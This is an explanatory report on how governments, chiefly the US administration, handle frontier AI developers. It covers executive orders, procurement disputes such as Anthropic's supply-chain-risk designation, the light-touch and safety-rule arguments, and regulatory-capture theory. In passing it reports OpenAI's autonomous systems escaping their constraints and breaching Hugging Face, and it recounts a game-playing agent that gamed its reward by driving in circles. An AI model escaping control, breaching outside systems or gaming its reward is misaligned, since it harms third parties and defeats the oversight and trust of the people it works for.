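# How governments deal with frontier AI developers: regulation, light-touch policy and the disputes with safety-focused companies

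## Who regulates frontier AI, and with what powers

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that is among the most capable yet built. The few companies that train such models are usually called frontier AI developers. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Since 2023 governments have been trying to decide what they may demand of these companies. In the United States, Congress has passed no law that broadly regulates the development or use of AI, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), so most of this work has fallen to the president and the agencies under him.

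Because the frontier keeps moving, officials need a measurable way to define which models their rules cover. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. President Donald Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), uses cyber skill instead. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using a classified benchmark of their skill at cyber operations. Computation is easy to check but only a rough measure of danger. Cyber skill is closer to what officials fear, but because the threshold is secret, developers can't work out for themselves whether a model is covered. They have to ask the government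 through a channel the order sets up.

Governments have several reasons to single out frontier developers. An ordinary software firm writes a program for a known task, whereas a frontier developer trains a model and then finds out much of what it can do by testing. A model that helps a bank find security flaws in its software can also help a thief find them. The model itself might do the damage. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports that in July 2026 autonomous systems belonging to OpenAI escaped their constraints and breached Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. Governments also want these models for their armies and spy agencies, so the developers are suppliers as well as possible subjects of regulation.

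### Two stances

Light-touch policy is the position that governments should rely on existing law and voluntary cooperation and add few or no duties for developers. In line with this view, Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force on AI, has argued that consumer-protection law, product-liability law, and agencies such as the Justice Department can deal with harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

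Advocates of safety-oriented policy think developers of the most capable models should have binding duties, such as testing, disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed five rules to US lawmakers on November 30, 2026. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that they include mandatory tests by state agencies or licensed third parties, and a power to block the training or use of a model whose safeguards have not kept up with its capabilities.

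Both labels describe attitudes to general rules and are a poor guide to how an administration will treat a particular company or model. The Trump administration professes a light touch, but in June 2026 it pressed for limits on the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which quickly drew opposition (Combs, 2026, *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire*). AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation called the ad hoc crackdown worse than anything President Joe Biden had proposed, according to a Politico report cited in Constantin (2026), *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*.

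### What a president can do without a new statute

The most familiar tool is the executive order, a written instruction from the president to federal agencies, which carry it out using the powers they already have. In the June order, Trump gave several departments 30 days to strengthen the government's own cyber defenses and told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. An order can also have little effect on industry. Executive Order 14434, of September 29, 2026, requires agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" and starts a 60-day process to draft a new statutory definition for Congress to consider. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order puts no obligations on private parties.

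Agencies can test models if developers agree. The June order provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer gives the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, who get early access partly to secure critical infrastructure. The law firm Lathrop GPM warns its clients, though, that companies could come to feel obliged to comply with the classified benchmarks and access windows.

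The government has firmer authority when it buys AI. Like any customer, it can set terms and turn down a supplier that refuses them. Two procurement statutes also let the Pentagon designate a company a supply-chain risk and exclude its products from the Pentagon's own systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon. A dispute over one contract can therefore affect firms that had no part in it and matter well beyond the contract's value. But a designation does not ban all sales. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling upholding Anthropic's designation did not bar the company from the federal government as a whole.

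The Commerce Department administers export controls under a separate statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Officials can use them to forbid giving a technology to foreign persons, including foreign nationals inside the United States. An export-control directive on a model can therefore cut off some of the developer's own employees as well as its customers abroad.

Agencies can also investigate and sue under laws not written for AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can act against a developer that misleads the public about its safeguards. The Justice Department prosecutes computer crime and can join lawsuits that others bring, as it did when xAI challenged Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (the law firm Pillsbury mentions the case in its account of the June order).

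Finally, a president can ask companies to make voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls and audits. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but it has told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that sells to the government or needs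 its goodwill may find such a request hard to ignore. According to Arnold & Porter, voluntary commitments can also have a slower legal effect by shaping what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

### What a president cannot do alone

None of these tools lets the president impose general duties on developers at will. An executive order cannot make new law and must rest on the Constitution or a statute, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in 1952, when it ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills because neither the Constitution nor Congress had given him the power. Most orders govern officials and agencies and affect private individuals only indirectly, according to a 1957 House committee report quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*.

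An executive order can bind private parties directly where Congress has already given the president the power to do so. The Conference Board gives the example of President George H. W. Bush, who banned financial transactions with Iraq by order in 1990 under a 1977 emergency-powers act. On a smaller scale, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety invoked the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report on very large training runs. What an order can require of companies therefore depends on the statute behind it. No current federal statute plainly lets a president require every frontier developer to submit its models for testing, admit auditors or wait before release, and Trump did not claim such a power in his June order. Section 3 of that order expressly rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

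Executive orders are also easy to undo, and Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, and California and New York have passed their own laws on frontier models. Trump's order of December 11, 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for proposals that Congress could enact. The law firm Lathrop GPM advises that companies have to treat the state laws as enforceable until a court or Congress acts.

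In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the prime minister normally leads the majority in the House of Commons, so the ministers who run the departments can also expect to pass the bills they write. A US president has to persuade Congress, which the other party may control. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, much as its American counterpart does. The British government could write those tests into law if enough of its own MPs supported the bill.

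The European Commission, the EU's executive, has no such majority. It proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments decide whether to adopt them. Once they adopt one, though, the Commission may have strong powers to enforce it. Under the AI Act, it can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, restrict its availability on the European market or withdraw it, and, from August 2026 on the Act's timetable, impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It lacks most of the American president's other leverage, since it has no army to buy for and no equivalent of the NSA.

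### The agencies and officials

Four US bodies recur in these disputes:

- The Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, administers export controls. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and which went by the name US AI Safety Institute until 2025.
- The Pentagon buys AI for the armed forces. Its statutory name is the Department of Defense; the Trump administration calls it the Department of War.
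- The Treasury, under Secretary Scott Bessent, has the job under the June order of forming a clearinghouse where industry and government coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and their repair.
- The FTC, under Chairman Andrew Ferguson, enforces consumer-protection and competition law.

The officials who appear most often are these:

- Donald Trump has been president since January 20, 2025, and served a first term from 2017 to 2021.
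- David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's first AI and crypto "czar", an informal title for a White House coordinator. He stepped down in 2026, became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and still advises Trump on AI.
- Pete Hegseth has headed the Pentagon since January 2025, with the title secretary of war in the administration's usage.
- Emil Michael is the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in office since May 2025, and a member of the Super Intelligence Force.
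- Jay Clayton has been director of national intelligence since August 3, 2026 and chair of the Super Intelligence Force since October. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, from May 2017 to December 2020, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, and later served as the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan.

Ferguson, Clayton and Michael sit on the task force with Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent as members.

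### Why Anthropic is so often in conflict

Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, in 2021. It is the clearest example of a safety-focused developer, meaning a frontier developer that publicly asks for binding safety rules or limits the use of its own models on safety grounds. Anthropic does both, and each has led to a separate dispute.

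One dispute between Anthropic and the administration is over policy. Anthropic wants mandatory rules at home and tighter controls on chip exports to China, while the administration has mostly wanted to avoid new rules and delay. In October 2025 Sacks, then the AI czar, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", a remark cited in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article sympathetic to him. Regulatory capture here means regulation that ends up serving the regulated companies, for example by burdening their smaller rivals. Wilcox (2026) extends the charge in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, a hostile opinion column, arguing that Anthropic keeps its own models closed and gains when officials grow suspicious of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He also objects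 that it has hired national security and White House officials from the Biden years.

The other dispute is over a Pentagon contract. Anthropic had a $200 million agreement and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and in March 2026 it designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic says the designation was retaliation for its public views, while the Pentagon says it was a judgment about whether it can rely on the product. A court in California ruled for Anthropic and an appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon, in cases about designations under different statutes. Anthropic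 has since challenged the Washington ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The second dispute was over a Pentagon contract, so it could arise only because Anthropic already worked closely with the government. Asking for strict rules would not have caused it without those sales to the Pentagon.

Not everyone in the administration opposed Anthropic. Lutnick said in early September 2026 that the company was "back on the right side" (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick*), while the Pentagon was still defending its designation of the company in court. In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a stock-market listing that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and Trump told reporters he had "a lot of respect" for Amodei (NDTV Profit, *'Bigger Than Industrial Revolution': Trump Praises Anthropic's Record IPO*).

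### Dates, October 2023 to December 2026

The table draws on the sources above and on three others. The White House lists its orders and announcements at *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, covers the draft order that Trump abandoned in May 2026. The latest entry comes from CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

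| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI safety | Lathrop GPM |
| Dec 2024 | President-elect Trump names Sacks AI and crypto czar | KUNR |
| Jan 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Lathrop GPM |
| Jan 23, 2025 | Trump orders officials to write an AI Action Plan | Lathrop GPM |
| Jul 23, 2025 | Trump signs orders on AI exports, data-center permits and "woke AI" in government | *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* |
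| Oct 2025 | Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture | Freedom Bunker |
| Dec 11, 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Lathrop GPM |
| Feb 27, 2026 | Trump and Hegseth announce that they will remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain | National Law Review |
| Mar 3, 2026 | Hegseth issues a formal supply-chain-risk determination against Anthropic | National Law Review |
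| May 21, 2026 | Trump rejects a draft order on frontier AI hours before the planned signing | BGR |
| Jun 2, 2026 | Trump signs a scaled-back order with voluntary pre-release testing | AGORA |
| Jun 5, 2026 | The White House announces a directive on AI in national security agencies | *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* |
| Late Jun 2026 | Criticism mounts of White House limits on new Anthropic and OpenAI models | Combs |
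| Jul 2026 | OpenAI's autonomous systems breach Hugging Face | Khaleej Times |
| Aug 27, 2026 | A federal court in California sets aside one designation of Anthropic | National Law Review |
| Sep 2, 2026 | Axios reports Lutnick's remark that Anthropic is "back on the right side" | Curi |
| Sep 25, 2026 | The federal appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation | National Law Review |
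| Sep 29, 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14434 and, with six companies, the Accord | Arnold & Porter |
| Oct 4, 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force under Clayton | KUNR |
| By Oct 16, 2026 | The task force starts work and tells developers to report incidents | Stan |
| Nov 2026 | Anthropic lists its shares on Nasdaq, and Trump praises Amodei | NDTV Profit |
| Nov 30, 2026 | Amodei proposes five binding rules for frontier developers | InfoCom |
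| Dec 3, 2026 | Officials and the Accord's six signatories set dates for its first controls | CNA |

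## The case for light-touch policy and the case for safety rules

The two stances rest on a few arguments, and some people and companies accept arguments from both sides. Anthropic, for instance, wants both a US lead over China and binding safety rules.

### The race with China

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. The reasoning behind the phrase is roughly that the country with the most capable AI will gain a large economic and military advantage, that the United States is ahead but could lose its lead, and that safety rules slow American developers but not Chinese ones. On this view, the United States should have few such rules.

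In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic welcomed much of the administration's plan but called strict chip-export controls and transparency standards crucial to keeping America's AI lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the claim that safety rules are what put that lead at risk. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), he wrote that the real danger is selling China chips it can't make itself, and that one state law covering only the largest companies matters much less. Chip controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in supporting them.

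Amodei doesn't say in his statement how large the American lead is, though how much a rule would hurt depends on it. Suppose a rule holds back every new model for 30 days, the longest period of government access under the voluntary framework of June 2026. That would use up a third of a three-month lead, but only about a twelfth of a one-year lead. If developers can train the next model while officials test the last one, the delays don't add up, so the next model also comes out 30 days late, not 60. A rule that stopped training during the tests would be much worse, because each delay would add to the one before.

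So a small lead is a good reason to avoid rules that cause long delays. It's also a reason to protect the lead in other ways. Capital Brief's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei denies call to ban open weight models* reports that Amodei asked the government in July 2026 to crack down on distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a frontier model.

A small lead over China doesn't by itself justify exempting developers from all duties. Publishing a safety protocol takes staff time but needn't delay a release. Scrapping rules wouldn't necessarily widen the lead either, since Chinese progress also depends on chips and on what Chinese companies can copy.

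A small lead over Chinese developers weakens the case for keeping a dangerous model off the market. If one of them will release something similar in three months, the restriction protects people for only three months. The delay may still be worthwhile if banks and power companies use it to repair their software.

### Innovation and uncertainty

The innovation argument is that compliance takes money and time that companies could have spent on research. This burdens small firms most, because many compliance costs don't shrink with the size of the firm. If AI will bring large benefits, and if small firms supply many of the new ideas, then even modest rules could keep a lot of those benefits from the public. David Sacks made the argument about small firms in a post on X, complaining of a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running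 a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Other industries give this some support. The economist Sam Peltzman says established firms can handle the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far better than small innovators can. He also says the compliance costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to exit, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Peltzman still thinks such rules can do more good than harm.

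Defenders of safety rules reply that lawmakers can exempt small firms, and that having no rules also causes harm. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues cite thalidomide, a drug that caused thousands of birth defects and deaths because standards for testing drugs before release were inadequate. They also found that "regulation stifles innovation" was among the most common justifications for industry influence in the news articles they studied, though how often people use the argument doesn't show whether it's true.

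Uncertainty is another reason to wait. Lawmakers write bad rules for things they don't understand, AI changes faster than anyone can collect evidence about it, and bad statutes are hard to repeal. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), rushing can also give the industry more power, because officials who know they lack expertise ask for help and the dominant companies provide it.

This is a serious objection to detailed technical standards, but a much weaker one to rules that make companies disclose what they know, because those rules would reduce the uncertainty. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asked for such rules in an October 2025 speech, published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He told people who worry about AI systems with the wrong goals to "force us to publish details on this". He wanted a disclosure system in place before a crisis, so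 that officials would have some information when it came.

### Four arguments for binding rules

One argument for safety rules is that a developer keeps the revenue from its model, while other people may bear much of the damage if the model goes wrong. A company that looks only at its own profits will therefore spend too little on safety, and the government should make it spend more. Hugging Face suffered this kind of harm in July 2026, when OpenAI's systems broke into it. Capital Brief quotes Amodei as saying that month, in a dispute over open-weight models, that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing".

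Supporters of a light touch reply that victims can already sue, and that the threat of lawsuits makes companies careful. This works when the victim can show who caused the harm and the developer can pay for it, but it fails if the damage is larger than everything the developer owns. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how bad a plausible accident could be.

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose testing a model properly takes two months. A company that does it may lose customers to a rival that skips the tests. Every company might prefer that they all test, but none can make that happen by testing on its own. A rule requiring all of them to test would solve this.

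Amodei says Anthropic's restraint has already lost it significant short-term revenue, because it refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. But its annualized revenue still grew from $1 billion to $7 billion in the nine months before his October 2025 statement, so the restraint clearly hasn't hurt its business severely. The revenue figures don't show whether Anthropic would have grown even faster without the restraint or whether customers like buying from a careful company.

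Some advocates of safety rules worry most about accidents that nobody can undo. Regulators usually write rules in response to accidents, which works only if society can still learn from them. These advocates argue that if an AI accident could do permanent damage, the rules have to be in place before it happens.

In his speech, Clark explains why he fears such an accident. In 2016 he and Amodei, who were both at OpenAI, wrote about an AI agent trained to play a boat-racing game. The agent learned to score more by driving in circles, hitting the same target and setting itself on fire, so it never finished the race. Clark thinks today's language models have the same basic problem, because their training rewards something that only roughly matches what people want. He adds that models now write some of the code used to build their successors. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei doubts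 that our institutions are mature enough to handle the power AI will bring.

A skeptic can accept the story about the boat and still think a faulty game player is weak evidence that AI could cause a permanent catastrophe. Delaying AI can also do permanent harm, for example to people who die before it helps to find a cure. It's also unclear what the argument would justify. The journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark why private companies should build AI at all if it resembles a nuclear weapon. Clark compared AI to a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once. If that comparison is right, regulators would have to control the weapons without closing the factory, and tell the products apart early enough to act.

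The last argument is that voluntary promises are weak. A company can drop a promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is often when the public needs it most. Outsiders also may not be able to check whether the company has kept it. So if safety matters enough to promise, the government should require it. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that many companies that back AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

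Supporters of light-touch policy reply that companies can adopt promises quickly, and that reputation, contracts and consumer-protection law all put some pressure on them to keep their word. A law may also do less than a promise that a company has reason to keep, if nobody has the staff or knowledge to enforce the law. An interviewee from a philanthropic foundation told Wei and colleagues that technology companies had sometimes broken existing rules for about ten years because enforcers didn't understand what was happening, and gave the example of racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook.

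### How a company can gain from being regulated

The light-touch argument that applies most directly to Anthropic is regulatory capture. Its proponents argue that regulated companies have more at stake in a rule than the public does, and will use their greater money and information to shape it for their own benefit. They conclude that a new AI regulator would end up protecting the leading developers from competition, so the government shouldn't create one.

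The modern version of the idea comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He claimed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and that it operates mainly for the industry's benefit. (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.)

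Stigler argued that an industry may ask for rules that limit entry instead of cash because cash attracts new firms, which take a share of it. In his main example, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Oil refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share the cash with new refiners. Industries also seek subsidies, help with fixing prices, and rules against substitutes, as when butter producers try to suppress margarine.

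He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances, so he expected stricter limits in states where the average rail journey was short. He expected looser limits where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. The data fitted all three predictions, and together the factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks.

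This is good evidence that interest groups affect rules, but it doesn't show that industries usually control them. A critic in ProMarket, published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists the words "as a rule" first among the article's weaknesses.

In 1983 two other economists explained how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, imagine a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. A new product standard raises the small firms' costs, so they produce less or leave the market. The dominant firm can then sell the same quantity as before at a higher price. If that price rises by ΔP and the dominant firm's average cost rises by ΔAC, the firm gains whenever

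ΔP > ΔAC.

A developer that uses a safety rule to raise its rivals' costs gains even if no rival closes, and it doesn't have to lose money first, as it would in a price war. But the price can't rise much if customers can easily switch to something else, such as a free open-weight model that the rule doesn't cover. The developer would therefore want the rule to cover open-weight models as well.

Some evidence suggests that large companies do behave this way. Macedoni and Weinberger trained a classifier to infer from more than 20,000 US lobbying reports whether companies supported or opposed regulation. Companies at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support restrictive rules than those at the 25th. The link was strongest in concentrated industries and where most compliance costs were fixed. Among firms of similar size, however, those with heavy investments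 in physical equipment tended to oppose regulation, because refitting is expensive. It's hard to predict from this how frontier developers will behave, because they are large and their models are easy to modify, but they also depend on very expensive data centers.

### Research on influence over AI rules

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and other experts on AI policy. They did not contact anyone who was then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They define capture as industry influence that causes a policy outcome against the public interest. A company can therefore capture policy by blocking a useful rule as well as by obtaining a harmful one.

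The experts' main worry was that companies would get weak rules or none. They also thought companies influenced policy largely by shaping the debate. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in ten and control of information in nine. The published version by Wei and colleagues adds two channels, the media and officials' deference to high-status people, which came up in seven interviews each. Most interviewees didn't think the industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

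Only three of them discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two doubted that it was happening. One said that AI companies weren't yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they hadn't managed to commercialize their products. That reason no longer holds, given Anthropic's later revenue. The other said that such barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. That still seems right for companies building a frontier model from scratch, but not for a startup that adapts an open-weight model at much lower cost.

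More recent studies use documents as evidence. Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They call the problem an emergency, but they state that they didn't try to measure how much capture occurs. Such a count also depends on what reporters choose to cover.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 possible federal actions on AI. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil-society groups supplied more research and legal sources. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have contained more evidence than others did. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to capture. It did not cover private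 meetings and dinners, which Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought mattered a great deal.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It puts more weight on the risk that the many other groups AI threatens, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies, would push a regulator to protect them.

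### The exchange of October 2025

Clark published his speech in his newsletter on October 13, 2025. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and said he was both optimistic about the technology and "deeply afraid". He asked for disclosure but few other specific policies. Mostly he wanted companies to talk to far more people about their concerns. He also said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things".

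Sacks replied on X the next day, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). In that reply, he accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering and held the company "principally responsible" for the wave of state regulation. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman publicly sided with Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

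The theory above suggests how Sacks's charge could be true. A large company tells the public that AI is frightening, the public demands rules, and the rules weigh most on smaller rivals. Clark's remark about a crisis and Anthropic's support for state legislation both fit this account. But Clark and Amodei were writing about unsafe AI in 2016, years before they had a company that could gain from regulation, so it is hard to believe that they invented the fear for commercial reasons. Even if they are sincere, they could still profit from the rules they want.

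In his answer, published on October 21, Amodei wrote that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but couldn't wait for Congress, so it had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. He said Anthropic had backed the law's exemption for companies with annual revenue below $500 million and had proposed an early version of it. He defended the company's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws by noting that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove it. He added that tens of thousands of startups buy from Anthropic and that "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us."

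The exemption is a strong point in Anthropic's favor. The argument about customers is weaker, because most startups that pay for Claude aren't trying to replace it. Anthropic could want those startups to do well and still prefer that nobody trained a cheap rival model.

### Who bears the cost

A simple calculation shows why the exemption matters so much. Suppose a safety rule costs each covered company $10 million a year, whatever its size. This figure is invented for illustration and isn't an estimate of what SB 53 costs. The last row uses Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2025.

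| Annual revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost if firms below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% of revenue | Nothing |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $7 billion | 0.14% | 0.14% |

Without an exemption, the rule is ten times as great a burden for the $50 million firm as for the $500 million firm. The exemption removes the smaller firm's cost and leaves the larger firm's unchanged. The claim that Anthropic wanted to burden startups therefore looks weak in the case of SB 53.

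The exemption doesn't remove every advantage of size. Among the companies that must comply, the cost falls much more heavily on the $500 million firm than on Anthropic, so a growing challenger might have a real complaint. An exemption also doesn't prove that large companies acted generously. Stigler observed that small firms have more political influence than their market share would suggest. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. Startups may also have enough political influence to win exemptions themselves.

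In July 2026, Amodei denied wanting to ban open-weight models, but he asked for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model. If the tests cost $10 million and the law has no revenue exemption, a firm with $50 million in revenue would spend 20 percent of it on testing. Anthropic can answer that a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. I think the main difficulty is that an exemption that protects competition also lets some dangerous models go untested.

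### What would prove or disprove the charge

A company's support for a rule isn't enough to prove regulatory capture. The Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, define capture as regulation consistently moving away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To prove capture by Anthropic, we would need to know what the company intended, whether it had any effect, and what a rule in the public interest would have looked like. Engstrom (2013) stresses how difficult the last question is. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that researchers can use the purposes of existing statutes to measure the public interest, but that doesn't help much here because Congress has passed no broad law on frontier AI.

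Some kinds of evidence would still move a fair-minded person toward Sacks's view:

- internal messages in which Anthropic's staff discuss using rules to hold back competitors;
- private lobbying against the exemptions that the company supports in public;
- a requirement that Anthropic already meets, that rivals can meet only at great expense, and that does little for safety.

Other evidence would count against Sacks. Early drafts of SB 53 or lobbying records could confirm Amodei's account of the exemption. Anthropic's case would also be stronger if it supported rules that cost it more than its rivals, or if experts with nothing to gain made similar proposals. In the sentences that Pietsch quotes, Sacks asserts a strategy but offers no evidence of intent.

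An accusation of regulatory capture is weak evidence of capture. *Regulatory Capture's Self-Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups were more likely to call a process captured when they hadn't got what they wanted. Companies and investors who oppose AI rules also have money at stake, and some have pledged tens of millions of dollars to political campaigns for industry-friendly policy. If they defeat a rule the public needs, that also counts as capture under Wei and colleagues' definition.

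## Setting policy by executive order

Presidents on both sides of the argument have relied on executive orders because an order needs only the president's signature. Three orders affect frontier developers most directly, and only the first, Joe Biden's, required companies to do anything. The table compares them with the AI Action Plan, a policy document that the second order called for.

| Instrument | Legal basis | Tasks for agencies | Asked of developers | Duration |
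|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, Oct 30, 2023 | General presidential authority, plus the Defense Production Act for the reports | Collect reports, write testing guidance and much else | Report on very large training runs (mandatory) | Under 15 months |
| Executive Order 14179, Jan 23, 2025 | General presidential authority | Review actions taken under Biden's order; write a plan | Nothing | No end date |
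| AI Action Plan, Jul 23, 2025 | None of its own | Follow its recommendations using existing powers | Cooperate with government evaluations | No end date |
| Executive Order 14409, Jun 2, 2026 | General presidential authority | Strengthen cyber defenses; design a benchmark and a framework | Give the government early access to covered models (voluntary) | No end date |

### Biden's reporting duty

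Biden's order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training or planning to train very large models. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act, and at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to describe the training, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how the model did in safety tests. They didn't need permission to train or release anything.

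Biden's executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act to make its reporting requirement for developers binding. Congress passed the act during the Korean War so that presidents could direct industry for defense, and it lets the government demand information from companies. Critics said Congress had never meant it for AI developers in peacetime, but no court ruled on the objection while the order was in force. In January 2024 the Biden White House said Commerce was using the act to compel reports. Commerce proposed a rule for quarterly reporting that September but hadn't finalized it when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

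The revocation did not change the act itself, so a later president could try the same thing again. The threshold of 10^26 operations also survived in state law. California, New York and Illinois all use it to define a frontier model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

### Trump's first order and the Action Plan

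Revoking an order doesn't automatically cancel the rules and memoranda that agencies have issued under it. In his order of January 23, 2025, Trump therefore told officials to review agencies' actions under Biden's order and suspend or rescind any that conflicted with the new goal of American AI dominance. He also gave White House advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025) describes the 28-page plan as centered on beating China and speeding up AI development. The plan had no legal force of its own, but on the same day Trump signed three orders that put parts of it into effect. One used the government's purchasing power to try to keep "woke" AI out of federal contracts.

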